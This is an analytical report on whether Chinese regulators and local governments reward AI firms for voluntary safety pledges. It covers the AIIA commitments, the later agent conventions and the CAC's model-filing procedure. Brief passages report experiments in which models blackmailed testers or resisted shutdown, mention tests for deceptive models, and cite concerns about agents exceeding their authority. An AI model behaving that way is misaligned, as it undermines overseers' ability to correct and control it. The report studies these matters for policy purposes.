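# Beijing's endorsement and regulatory favor as rewards for Chinese firms' AI safety commitments

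## Who Chinese AI firms answer to, and what the state can give them

The companies that build large AI models in China, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, need the state's permission to offer a chatbot to the public. Many also want its money, a say in the technical standards their products must meet, and the political standing that comes with an invitation from the leadership. Some have also made safety commitments, which are voluntary promises to test their models for dangers and control those dangers. Seventeen Chinese companies signed one such pledge in December 2024.

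Whether the state rewards AI safety commitments matters to anyone abroad who wants Chinese firms to make more of them and keep them. If officials already favor firms that take safety seriously, outsiders can strengthen that incentive. If officials favor firms for other reasons, a foreign offer has to supply the incentive itself, and may have to go to Beijing before it can reach any company. Answering this question requires looking at individual authorities rather than the state as a whole, because the powers that matter to an AI firm are divided among several authorities that want different things.

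### The authorities and their powers

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, controls the approval that AI firms need most. A company must complete the CAC's filing procedure, which works much like a licence, before it can offer a generative AI service to the Chinese public. Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* describes the CAC as the lead author and enforcer of China's binding AI rules, which cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes, generative AI and the labeling of AI-made content. The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission under Cai Qi, President Xi Jinping's chief of staff, which gives its officials ready access to China's top leaders.

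TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, sits under the CAC and writes the detailed standards developers follow to comply. It also issues non-binding guidance. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has not rushed to add binding rules to those it already has for generative AI, and maintains its influence through TC260's yearly updates to a safety framework. That leaves firms some room to act voluntarily, by doing things the law does not already require.

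The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), by contrast, promotes the AI industry and sets industry standards. It was the lead author of the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, a plan for using large models and AI agents in fields from pharmaceuticals to semiconductors. MIIT co-signs the CAC's AI regulations and does much of the technical work behind them, partly through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry. CAICT has run a safety benchmark for Chinese models since April 2024. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) explains that CAICT works with the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) to get companies to take part. MIIT guides this consortium, and CAICT acts as its secretariat. The AIIA also published the December 2024 pledge.

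In theory, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, stands above the disputes between AI's regulators and its promoters. The leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries after ChatGPT appeared. Nobody announced this, and Sheehan says the mechanism and its effectiveness are hard to judge from outside. Sheehan also heard that parts of the bureaucracy had competed to own the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), and that the NDRC is in charge of it. CnAISDA is a network of institutes that China presents abroad as its counterpart to an AI safety institute.

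Much of the tangible help a young company receives comes from cities and provinces. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that local governments offered AI firms office space, fast-tracked logistics, some computing and telecom resources, and access to city and provincial leaders, which people often describe as the most valuable of these. Those leaders have their own careers to consider, and the system assesses them on job creation, growth in business and the tax base, innovation output, and social stability. A model's refusal to help with a cyberattack doesn't obviously improve any of these measures, though a chatbot scandal could presumably hurt social stability.

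### Where their aims pull apart

The best-documented clash between control and growth is over the generative AI rules of 2023. According to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy since 2017, the CAC's April draft would have made developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, a standard no developer could meet. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed changes, while Baidu and other large companies lobbied quietly. The final version, released in July, adopted many of the experts' suggestions. The NDRC was listed as the second signatory, behind the CAC and ahead of five other agencies. Signature order is a rough gauge of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy, so this suggests that the NDRC, which is responsible for economic planning, had significant influence over the final rules.

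The Carnegie Endowment sees this episode as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders loosen the rules to let firms grow when they think the country is behind in technology, and tighten them when they feel strong. This account is persuasive for 2020 to 2024, but a single agency can call for both growth and control. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the NDRC, the ministry focused on growth, used its March 2026 work report to call for AI legislation and faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks.

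The division of powers complicates a firm's decision about whether to make a safety pledge. An alliance under MIIT's guidance collects the pledge, the CAC decides whether the product may launch, and a city government pays the subsidy. Signing can speed up a launch only if CAC officials care about a promise the firm made to another ministry's consortium. They may well care, since the two bodies work closely on regulations, but the division of powers doesn't require them to. A sensible manager would want to see an example before spending money on that assumption.

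### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so official translators have to choose an English term each time. Xi (2026) used it repeatedly in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the keynote address at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, 2026. In the official English version, it appears as "security" in one passage, "secure" in another and "safety and security" in a third. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a Chinese document therefore cannot tell from the phrase alone what the officials meant.

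Chinese regulators have mostly been concerned with public order. The central idea in the rules of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is content security, which means keeping a model from producing politically forbidden, illegal or harmful text and images. The CAC wanted to keep AI from upsetting its existing controls over online content. The China Media Project examined a 2025 CAC standard that lists 31 safety risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. It then asked approved chatbots to recommend exchange programs on Uyghur cultural preservation. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programs and answered with boilerplate about the government's care for ethnic cultures, which is plausibly a safe answer by the regulator's measure.

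"Safety" also has a national-security sense. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for a system to prevent and control AI risks, and it places his call in the context of global competition in technology.

Frontier risk is a separate category that covers severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with building weapons or mounting cyberattacks, or a system that escapes human control. Official usage has been widening to include these risks. Sheehan dates the change at the CAC and its subordinate bodies to roughly the last two years, and cites the framework that TC260 and a sister organization published in 2025, which gave loss of human control a significant place.

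Xi expressed the same concern in his Shanghai speech. He said that AI must stay "always under human control" and that governments should keep refining their measures to prevent loss of control (*shikong*). Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, identifies this as Xi's first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. In January he had raised it at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. Nine days before the Shanghai speech, he had told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword", a phrase that Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) interpreted as an escalation.

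Arcesati points out that "controllable" has been used in Chinese AI policy for years to mean political control, cybersecurity, and a preference for domestic technology. She finds it unclear whether the leaders are worried about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. The best hint that they might be is Xi's distinction between "inherent" and "secondary" risks, which suggests that some dangers come from the model itself and others from how people use it.

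Graylin and colleagues report differing impressions from two people who attended the same conference. Paul Triolo thought Xi's remarks on safety were groundbreaking and that the meaning of *anquan* was starting to change. Alvin Wang Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that safety still meant security and information control. He found that the leading labs generally treated it as a compliance obligation, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. The two accounts can both be right, because the officials who examine models keep using their existing checklist until someone rewrites it, even after a speech by Xi sets a direction.

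Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also in the DigiChina collection, expects the rewriting to come soon, with more capability testing before release and stricter limits on what developers may release. These changes would improve frontier safety, but they would also leave Beijing less room to reward voluntary commitments, because a firm can't distinguish itself by passing a test that every firm must pass.

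### What a firm can hope to get

From here on, "regulatory favor" means any benefit an authority can grant or withhold. For AI firms it comes in about six forms.

| Favor | What it means for an AI firm | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A lawful public launch | CAC |
| Speed | A shorter wait for that launch | CAC |
| Money | Subsidies, computing power, office space, state investment | Local governments, with some central funds |
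| Influence | A seat where experts draft standards, or a hearing before a rule becomes final | TC260, MIIT and its institutes, the CAC |
| Standing | Meetings with leaders, public praise, the air of a national champion | Party leadership, provincial and city leaders |
| Leniency | A warning in place of a fine, or no investigation at all | CAC and other enforcement agencies |

Regulatory leniency can be more valuable to a firm than it sounds, because the penalties it might avoid can be severe. During the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, the authorities fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and stopped the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute. Leniency is worth more when enforcement is stricter, and enforcement of AI rules intensified in 2026, partly because of labeling requirements, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).

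Official standing and state money also have drawbacks. The Carnegie Endowment warns that close attention from the party can make it harder for a company to raise foreign capital and win customers abroad. Graylin and colleagues found that firms planning to expand overseas often resist government requests for an equity stake, for much the same reason.

Permission to launch a model is different from a reward for a voluntary safety commitment. A company that files its model with the CAC, passes and launches has received something valuable in return for safety work of a sort, but it was obeying a binding rule, and every other company that obeys the rule can expect the same. A firm is rewarded for a voluntary act when it does more than the law demands and an authority treats it better than a competitor that only complied. Outsiders who hope that Beijing's favor will draw firms into safety commitments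 are hoping for this second kind of reward, and examples of firms benefiting from compliance do not show that it exists.

### When a commitment pays

A simple inequality makes the distinction exact. Call the value of the favor to the firm V. Let p1 be the firm's chance of getting it if the firm makes the commitment, p0 its chance if it does not, and c the cost of the commitment, after subtracting whatever the firm gains from it anyway, such as the trust of its customers. The firm comes out ahead only if

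V × (p1 − p0) > c

The left-hand side depends on both the size of the favor and how much the commitment changes the firm's chances of getting it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a city offers a grant of 10 million yuan. A developer estimates its chance of winning at 30 percent without a safety commitment and 45 percent if it commits to having outside experts test its models for dangerous capabilities. The commitment then has an expected value of 10 million × 0.15, or 1.5 million yuan. The firm should commit if the testing costs 1 million yuan. If the testing costs 2 million, the firm should commit only if the city raises the grant above about 13.3 million or gives committed firms an advantage of more than 20 percentage points.

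With everything else the same, the city could instead pay the grant to every firm whose model has completed the CAC filing and set no other conditions. A developer with a filed model would then get the money whether or not it commits to the outside tests, so p1 and p0 would both be 1. Their difference would be zero, and so would the left-hand side, even if the grant were a hundred times larger. Such a grant may do a lot to get firms to file, and the filing may improve content security a good deal, but the grant adds no safety beyond what the rule already requires.

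In the same example, suppose the city favors committed firms but checks only whether they have signed. Signing costs almost nothing, so the developer signs and gets a 45 percent chance of the grant. Spending 2 million yuan on the tests it promised would not raise that chance, so the grant gives it no reason to run them. A favor can therefore attract signatories without changing how anybody builds a model. To change conduct, officials have to be able to observe it and make the favor depend on what they see.

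p1 and p0 can't be observed directly in real cases. One can sometimes see how firms that committed fared afterwards, but has to guess how they would have fared otherwise. Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei all signed the 2024 pledge, and companies of that size could expect attention from officials with or without it. If signatories enjoy more favor than other firms, their size may explain all of it. Better evidence would be a written rule that gives points for safety work, or two similar firms that made different choices and then got different treatment. Managers act on the chances they expect, so an unwritten preference that no firm has noticed doesn't affect their decisions.

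Four questions, put to each case, keep these things apart.

1. Is the benefit documented? An official notice, a public register or a company's own disclosure counts as documentation. A favor that somebody has inferred from good timing may be real, but it remains an inference.

2. Does the benefit depend on safety conduct? This is the question of whether p1 is greater than p0, and it includes whether officials look at what the firm does or only at what it signs.

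3. On which kind of safety does it depend? A reward for filtering political content and a reward for testing whether a model can help build a weapon may both appear in Chinese documents as rewards for *anquan*.

4. Who controls the benefit? A foreign government or company cannot hand out a CAC filing or a seat on TC260. It can offer only what it controls itself, and Beijing may be able to stop a firm from accepting even that.

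## The AI Industry Alliance's safety pledges, 2024 to 2026

Since December 2024, the AI Industry Alliance (AIIA) and its secretariat, CAICT, have organized a series of safety pledges by Chinese AI companies. No law requires companies to sign, so the signatories are the obvious companies to study to see whether officials reward firms for doing more than the law demands. Other associations have since started collecting pledges, and by the end of 2026 there were five documents to compare.

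| Date | Document | Organizer | Who joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | AIIA and CAICT | 17 companies at first, 22 by January 2026 |
| July 2025 | China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework | CnAISDA, with CAICT in the lead | Research institutions |
| February 2026 | Agent safety commitments | AIIA | 13 companies |
| July 2026 | Pact on agents and personal data | China Internet Association | 31 companies at first |
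| November 2026 | Self-discipline convention on agents | China Federation of Internet Societies, with CAICT | 20 organizations |

### The promises of December 2024

Seventeen companies endorsed the AI Safety Commitments on December 24, 2024, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI. They included most of China's leading model developers: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI, and ByteDance through its cloud subsidiary Volcano Engine. DeepSeek signed about a month before its R1 model made it famous. One English version of the list calls it "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name. The others were older AI companies such as iFlytek and SenseTime, the security firm 360, Ant Group, China Mobile, and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot, which develops the Kimi models, was not among the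 signatories.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) has six clauses. In the first, a company promises to name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team, and manage risk throughout development and deployment. It also promises to define "realistic safety risk baselines" and to take appropriate precautions with open-source releases. In the second, the company promises that before it releases or updates a model, a red team, a group of experts who look for ways to make the model fail, will attack it. For large models, the priorities are how well the model understands, reasons and makes decisions, and how it performs in fields such as healthcare, finance and law.

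The third and fourth clauses mostly cover ordinary information security. Companies promise to catch data poisoning (the planting of corrupted examples in training data), encrypt operational data and control access to it, run regular penetration tests on their software and hardware, and have a plan for responding to incidents. In the fifth clause, they promise to disclose their safety measures and tell the public about their models' capabilities, limits and risks. The sixth covers research into new applications, including bias and "uncontrollable elements" in robots and in agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), and companies promise to publish what they find.

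A company could keep nearly all of these promises without testing whether its model can help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, neither of which the text mentions. The line on uncontrollable elements comes closest to addressing frontier risk, but it commits companies only to research and doesn't require them to act if a model turns out to be hard to control.

### Why the Seoul commitments are stricter

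Much of the pledge resembles the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024. Singer (2025) compared the two texts in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* and found similar promises on red-teaming, transparency and internal safety organization, some in identical words. Singer thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one. China often launches a domestic version of an international idea first, to give the idea Chinese roots. In 2023, for example, it announced its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration.

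The biggest difference is over risk thresholds, which are central to the Seoul commitments. A company decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests its models against that limit, and says what it will do if a model exceeds it. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, as saying that signatories had promised, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks. The 16 original signatories, of which Zhipu was the only Chinese model developer, promised to publish safety frameworks but did not yet set the thresholds. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that these would be decided at a later summit in France.

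The Chinese pledge has only the "realistic" baselines. Each company sets its own, and no clause commits it to hold back a model that falls short. Singer suggests that redlines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted to show it was embracing AI after its damaging crackdown on technology companies. The Chinese text is more demanding in other respects. It has fuller requirements for data and infrastructure, and its line on open-source releases applies to the kind of model DeepSeek is known for abroad.

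CAICT's follow-up was more ambitious than the pledge. Concordia AI reports that CAICT asked signatories to send details by March 15, 2025, including how they had organized their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety evaluations. It referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which both set thresholds, and encouraged them to share their own methods for evaluating risk. CAICT had no power to compel them to answer.

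It's also unclear what the signatories meant by red-teaming, a term the CAC uses too. According to China Media Project, the CAC's 2025 standard for generative AI requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least once a month. A key body in the drafting process helped write a set of sample questions that treats the democratization of Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Ten of the 17 signatories had input into the standard. China Media Project concludes that the standard, which puts political security first, is probably a fair guide to what "AI safety and security" means in the pledge.

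That conclusion seems too strong. The pledge contains nothing about political content, and a company can help one agency write censorship rules while promising penetration tests to another agency's consortium. But the overlap can make the pledge easier to meet. A company has to red-team its chatbot for the CAC in any case, and the second clause lets it count that work toward the pledge. If it does, the pledge requires almost no extra work and provides no new information about whether the model is dangerous.

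### What the companies disclosed

Eighteen companies disclosed 43 examples of their safety practices on a dedicated website in July 2025, according to CAICT's research report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026). The examples included team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency response.

By January 2026, 22 companies had signed the pledge, up from 17 at the start. Eighteen made disclosures, including at least 13 of the original 17, which is a good response to a request with no legal force. The content is thinner. The companies volunteered 43 examples, or about 2.4 per disclosing company, for a pledge with six clauses.

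Nobody appears to have checked the companies' safety disclosures. CAICT describes verification as a future step, in which sandbox trials and work with third parties could confirm that the disclosures are true and the measures work. Until then, officials cannot make a reward depend on whether a company did the safety work.

The CAICT report also suggests which kind of safety the companies practice. CAICT uses Alibaba's compliance points on personal information, content security, model security and intellectual property to illustrate how a developer sets its red lines, but it uses OpenAI to illustrate how a developer sets limits on frontier risk. Its examples of tests for deceptive models come from Anthropic, Apollo Research and other foreign groups. CAICT's researchers know about these dangers, because they describe experiments in which models blackmailed their testers or resisted being shut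 down. If a Chinese company had disclosed comparable work, the report would probably have included it, since it praises Chinese companies' practices elsewhere.

### The dispute over a "second round"

On July 26, 2025, CAICT and other members of the CnAISDA network, including Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, presented the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework at the World AI Conference in Shanghai.

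Observers disagree about whether this was a second round of commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) treated it as one and found that DeepSeek and other key companies were "conspicuously absent". If so, China's best-known developer had declined to renew its promises just as it was starting to get worldwide attention. According to a reply to the article, however, the document was the AIIA's plan for follow-up work, and no company had signed it yet. The reply added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed how they were carrying out the first pledge.

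The documents mostly support the reply. The framework's opening lines identify the members of CnAISDA as the parties making the commitments. The founding members on Concordia AI's list are universities, state-backed labs and government-affiliated think tanks, with no commercial AI developers. Unlike the 2024 pledge, the published framework doesn't end with a list of companies. CAICT's report counts the companies that signed the pledge in 2024 and afterwards, but for the framework it records only that CAICT led its release. CAICT planned to put the framework into practice with the companies that had signed the first pledge. We can therefore infer very little from DeepSeek's absence, because there seems to have been nothing for a company to sign.

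The reply isn't quite right to call the text a "work plan", since its clauses are promises in the same form as the original six. The reply is also the only source for the claim that DeepSeek took part in the July disclosures, because CAICT's report gives the number of companies but not their names. The claim is probably true, since at most four of the original signatories could have made no disclosures.

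The revision made small changes to the text. It added a seventh clause on international cooperation. The sixth clause now includes a promise to assess and prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios, which comes closer to covering weapons and cyberattacks than anything in the first version. But the revision dropped the reference to uncontrollable elements in agents and robots, and it still sets no thresholds.

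CnAISDA was well suited to a text aimed at foreigners. AI Frontiers describes it as mainly a platform for international engagement, with no dedicated staff or budget and no Chinese-language website. Two days after presenting the framework, CAICT launched another initiative that included foreign organizations. City News Service's *Open Source Safety Initiatives Unveiled as AI Agents Enter Everyday Business* (2025) reports that Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and the UN's industrial development agency joined CAICT in calling for safety standards for open-source models.

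### Pledges about agents

Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that 13 companies signed agent safety commitments in early February 2026, under the AIIA's leadership. Soon afterward, the agent OpenClaw spread through China and prompted a series of official warnings, the first from MIIT's vulnerability database on February 5. The AIIA then focused on the cloud providers that host such agents, collecting good practices and running security tests.

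Signing such documents was becoming routine for companies like Tencent. In July, another association, the China Internet Association, released a pact on how agents collect and use personal data. Its first signatories were Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 others, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The association released a separate pact at the same time for mini-programs, the small apps that run inside larger ones.

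The largest effort came on November 4, when 20 organizations launched a self-discipline convention on AI agents at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures. Four cover security defenses, trust, governance and user protection. The other four aim to build the agent industry by promoting shared infrastructure, interoperability, industrial use and wide access to the technology.

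The security measure is more specific about control than anything in the earlier texts. The Science and Technology Daily reporter 崔 (2026) explains in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约* that the founders promise to develop risk assessment, monitoring of agents while they run, and automatic cutoffs for abnormal behavior. They also promise to share information about risks and respond to them jointly. The dangers they want to prevent include agents exceeding their authority, leaking private data, and behaving uncontrollably (*xingwei shikong*). An outside tester could check whether a cutoff works, but a promise to conduct research is harder to check. Much of the convention, however, concerns connections between agents from different companies and platforms, which Ao Li, a vice president of CAICT, told 崔 were still at the stage of technical validation.

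The founders are a different group from the 2024 signatories. 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names most of them, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, the phone makers Honor, OPPO and Xiaomi, and several cybersecurity firms. DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax are not named. They may have declined, but it is equally possible that the organizers wanted the companies whose phones and platforms agents will run on.

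The convention also had a different origin. 快科技 reports that it carries out a task from a state policy on agents, which called on industry to strengthen its self-discipline. The CAC and the NDRC were among the agencies behind that policy. China Policy's *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* (2026) dates it to just over two weeks after Beijing blocked a foreign takeover of the agent company Manus. The China Federation of Internet Societies, which the CAC supervises, organized the convention, and CAICT worked with the companies to draft it. A promise to this federation is therefore more visible to the CAC, which approves launches, than a promise to MIIT's alliance alone. It's also less voluntary, because the state had already decided that something like the convention should exist.

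### What signatories got in return

None of these pledges is known to promise signatories anything from the state. The 2024 and 2025 texts contain nothing about faster filing, money, committee seats or lenient enforcement, and CAICT's account of the first year mentions no benefit to participating companies. No other known public document offers one. The only reward the 2024 pledge names for self-discipline is the trust of "the global community".

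The AIIA has benefits it can offer companies. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, reports in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) that the alliance had 1,439 member organizations at its meeting on February 3. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, said the alliance's priorities for the year included a national testing platform, closer ties between industry and finance, and more support for companies expanding overseas. Stronger self-discipline was a separate priority, and an MIIT official, Gan Xiaobin, also called for more self-regulation. SESEC does not report either of them saying that companies with good safety records would get priority for financing or overseas support.

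Singer makes the best case that signing the pledge has a hidden benefit for companies. Chinese industry initiatives usually align closely with government priorities, so MIIT's backing through CAICT gives the pledge more weight than a purely private promise would have. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a joint pledge on industry self-discipline. Singer writes that these recommendations became a foundation for China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If the 2024 pledge follows this precedent, companies that signed early might help write the rules they will later have to follow.

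This is plausible, but the precedent shows only that AIIA documents can influence regulation, not that signatories gain influence. CAICT officials led the working groups, and the ideas that reached the regulators may have been largely theirs. Members can also participate in the alliance without signing the AI Safety Commitments, and the great majority have not signed. A company that wants to influence a draft can join one of the 45 working groups and send good engineers. Signing would add to its influence only if officials listened more closely to signatories than to other members with similar expertise, and there is no evidence that they do.

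Ten signatories had input into the CAC standard, probably because they were large and knew the subject. China Media Project dates work on the standard to February 2024 at the latest, ten months before the pledge, so their involvement is weak evidence that signing was rewarded. The same is true of CAICT's research report, which acknowledges help from the signatories Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and China Mobile, but also from China Unicom and the Postal Savings Bank of China, which weren't among the first 17 signatories.

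Early signatories may have a more modest advantage. CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing AI risk, which covers organization, procedures and risk control, much the same ground as the pledge's first clause. A company that already has a safety leader and a specialist team will have less to do if customers or officials start asking for the standard. That benefit would come from the work, though, which the company could have done without signing. Signing also has a possible downside, because if pledges do turn into regulation, each signature makes it a little more likely that the company will face a binding rule.

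Some of the recognition for signing has come from abroad. China Daily reports that the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, highlighted the voluntary commitments by 17 Chinese companies. This helps Beijing, which wants credit for responsible AI, and gives CAICT a reason to keep collecting signatures. Each company gains little because the report credits them as a group.

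Investors are another audience for the pledges. Shenyan Zhineng, a Hong Kong-listed company much less famous than Alibaba or Tencent, was one of the founders of the November convention. The next day, the financial news site 东方财富网 reported its role in a headline, *《智能体发展自律公约》乌镇发布，深演智能成为发起单位* (2026), and included its stock code. Appearing on a list with CAICT and the technology giants may be reason enough for a small company to sign. This is a little like endorsement, although no official singled the company out for praise.

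Companies may also sign to avoid disfavor. A manager invited by a ministry's institute, or by a federation under the internet regulator, may worry more about the consequences of refusing than about any reward for accepting. In the previous section's inequality, a penalty for refusing lowers p0, the chance of favor without the commitment, which raises the value of signing just as a reward would. Fear of such a penalty would explain why companies keep signing documents that offer them nothing. However, there is no documented case of a company suffering for staying out, and because signing is so small a burden, even a vague worry would be enough to make a company sign.

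In *Corporate Social Responsibility Reporting in China*, Christopher Marquis and Cuili Qian (2014) studied an earlier kind of voluntary disclosure, the reports in which companies describe what they do for society. The government was signaling at the time that it wanted more of these reports. They used all such reports from about 1,600 listed Chinese companies between 2006 and 2009. They tested whether companies that depended on the government were more likely to publish a report, using measures such as state or private ownership and executives' seats on political councils. They also tested whether the reports matched what the companies actually did, comparing companies at higher and lower risk of government monitoring. They measured that risk by executives' ties to the bureaucracy and the development of government institutions in the company's region.

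The results generally supported both ideas. Political dependence helped explain which companies published reports, and companies were more likely to back their words with action where officials were likely to be watching. The study was about why companies report and whether they act on what they say, so it doesn't show that officials rewarded them for either. Listed companies writing about their social contributions in 2008 are also quite different from today's AI developers.

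Still, the pattern fits what we can see of the AI pledges. AI developers depend heavily on the state, and most of the leading ones signed. Officials monitor their content security closely, through the CAC's filing procedure and its bank of test questions, so we would expect companies to put real effort into it. On frontier risk, the pledges have produced voluntary disclosures that CAICT hopes to verify at some point. Until it does, officials will struggle to tell a company that spends heavily on testing for dangerous capabilities from one that only writes a good description of its safety team.

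## Filing a model with the Cyberspace Administration

The CAC is the authority best placed to reward a safety commitment because it can keep a model off the market. It could review committed firms' models sooner or overlook their smaller faults, and neither favor would cost it money. The extent to which it can do this depends on how filing works.

### Which services have to file

The legal basis is Article 17 of the 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. As the Han Kun lawyers 解石坡 and 赵攀 (2023) explain in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析*, the article requires providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms. The article sets no page counts, question totals or deadlines, so the details come from standards and from the officials who run the procedure.

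The Measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Two lawyers, 朱 and 吕 (2026), describe the common cases in *企业AI备案了吗？*. A company that gives a chatbot only to its own staff generally doesn't have to file. A company usually does if it trains its own model, or runs an unfiled open-weight model on its own servers and offers it to the public under its own name. A company that only connects its app to a model somebody else has filed can register the app instead, which is a lighter procedure. Writing prompts for the filed model or linking it to a collection of documents doesn't normally change this. Retraining the model might, but the rules don't specify how much retraining would require a filing.

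### From application to filing number

The Guangzhou city government describes six steps in its guide, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*:

1. The company contacts the CAC's provincial office and gets a filing form.
2. It prepares the documents, following the form and a list of assessment points.
3. It assesses its own model, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
4. It submits everything to the provincial office.
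5. Provincial officials review the documents and test the model. If the model fails, the company changes the documents or the model and submits again. If it passes, they send the application to the national CAC.
6. National officials review the documents and evaluate the model again. They then issue a filing number or make the company start over.

A filing includes the safety assessment report, the list of blocked keywords, the test questions, the rules for labeling training data, the user agreement and the privacy policy. Officials also get two kinds of test account, one with the company's added content filters and one without, so they can see whether the model itself avoids forbidden answers or a filter catches them afterwards. The CAC could also use the unfiltered access to look for dangerous capabilities if it wanted to.

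A Mercedes-Benz voice assistant passed both levels of review in 2025, when Beijing officials recommended it and several national authorities, including the CAC, then approved it, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025). The CAC publishes a list of the services that pass, and providers must prominently display the model's name and filing number.

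The CAC's local offices register products built on a filed model. The company behind such a product doesn't need to submit a safety assessment report, and it receives a launch number instead of a filing number.

### Checking the reported figures

ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* gives the most detailed figures on what filing requires in practice, though some are easier to confirm than others.

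| Requirement | Figure in ChinaTalk | What official sources or the 2025 standard add |
|---|---|---|
| Safety assessment report | Over 100 pages | Guangzhou requires the report but gives no length |
| Blocked keywords | At least 10,000 | Guangzhou requires a list but gives no number |
| Risk categories | 31 | The standard lists 31 |
| Test questions | 20,000 to 70,000 | The standard requires at least 2,000, updated monthly |
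| Review time | Two to five months | Beijing officials reported an average of four months, since cut to two |

The sources differ most on the number of test questions. ChinaTalk cites a range from the Wall Street Journal, the top of which is 35 times the minimum that China Media Project found in the standard. Both figures can be right, because a company that fears rejection has good reason to prepare far more questions than the minimum. The questions also check for excessive refusals, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot decline everything remotely sensitive.

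By October 31, 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and another 955 apps or functions had completed registration, according to the CAC's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025, 748 services had completed filing, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore approved 497 services in ten months, more than the 446 it approved in all of 2025.

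ChinaTalk's own total of more than 6,000 filings must be a count of something else. It credits Alibaba alone with 67 "products and algorithms", so the total probably includes the CAC's separate registry of algorithms. In *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), the Han Kun lawyers 解石坡, 任正奇 and 周浪西 trace that registry to the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023. One company can file many algorithms. The provider of a recommendation algorithm must file it within ten working days of starting the service, whereas a chatbot needs its model filing before launch. An entry in the algorithm registry therefore doesn't show that the CAC has approved a model.

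### What the review leaves out

Most of the documents on Guangzhou's list concern the model's training data, its outputs and the company's handling of user data. None specifically covers whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or hack a power grid. ChinaTalk finds that the CAC's rules and enforcement rarely emphasize weapons misuse or misalignment, and that officials have hardly reacted when leading Chinese companies did badly on tests for these risks.

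Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment contrasts California's AI law with Chinese rules in *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star. California's law requires companies to plan for a system that escapes human control or causes many deaths, while Chinese rules focus more on information control and data protection.

The procedure has two more gaps. A developer that uses a powerful model only inside its own company generally doesn't have to file it, however dangerous the model is. Updates also seem to get little attention. For September and October 2026, the CAC announced 133 new filings and a change to just one existing filing. Developers update their models much more often than that, so most new versions probably reach users without a new filing, and a model could become much more capable after its review.

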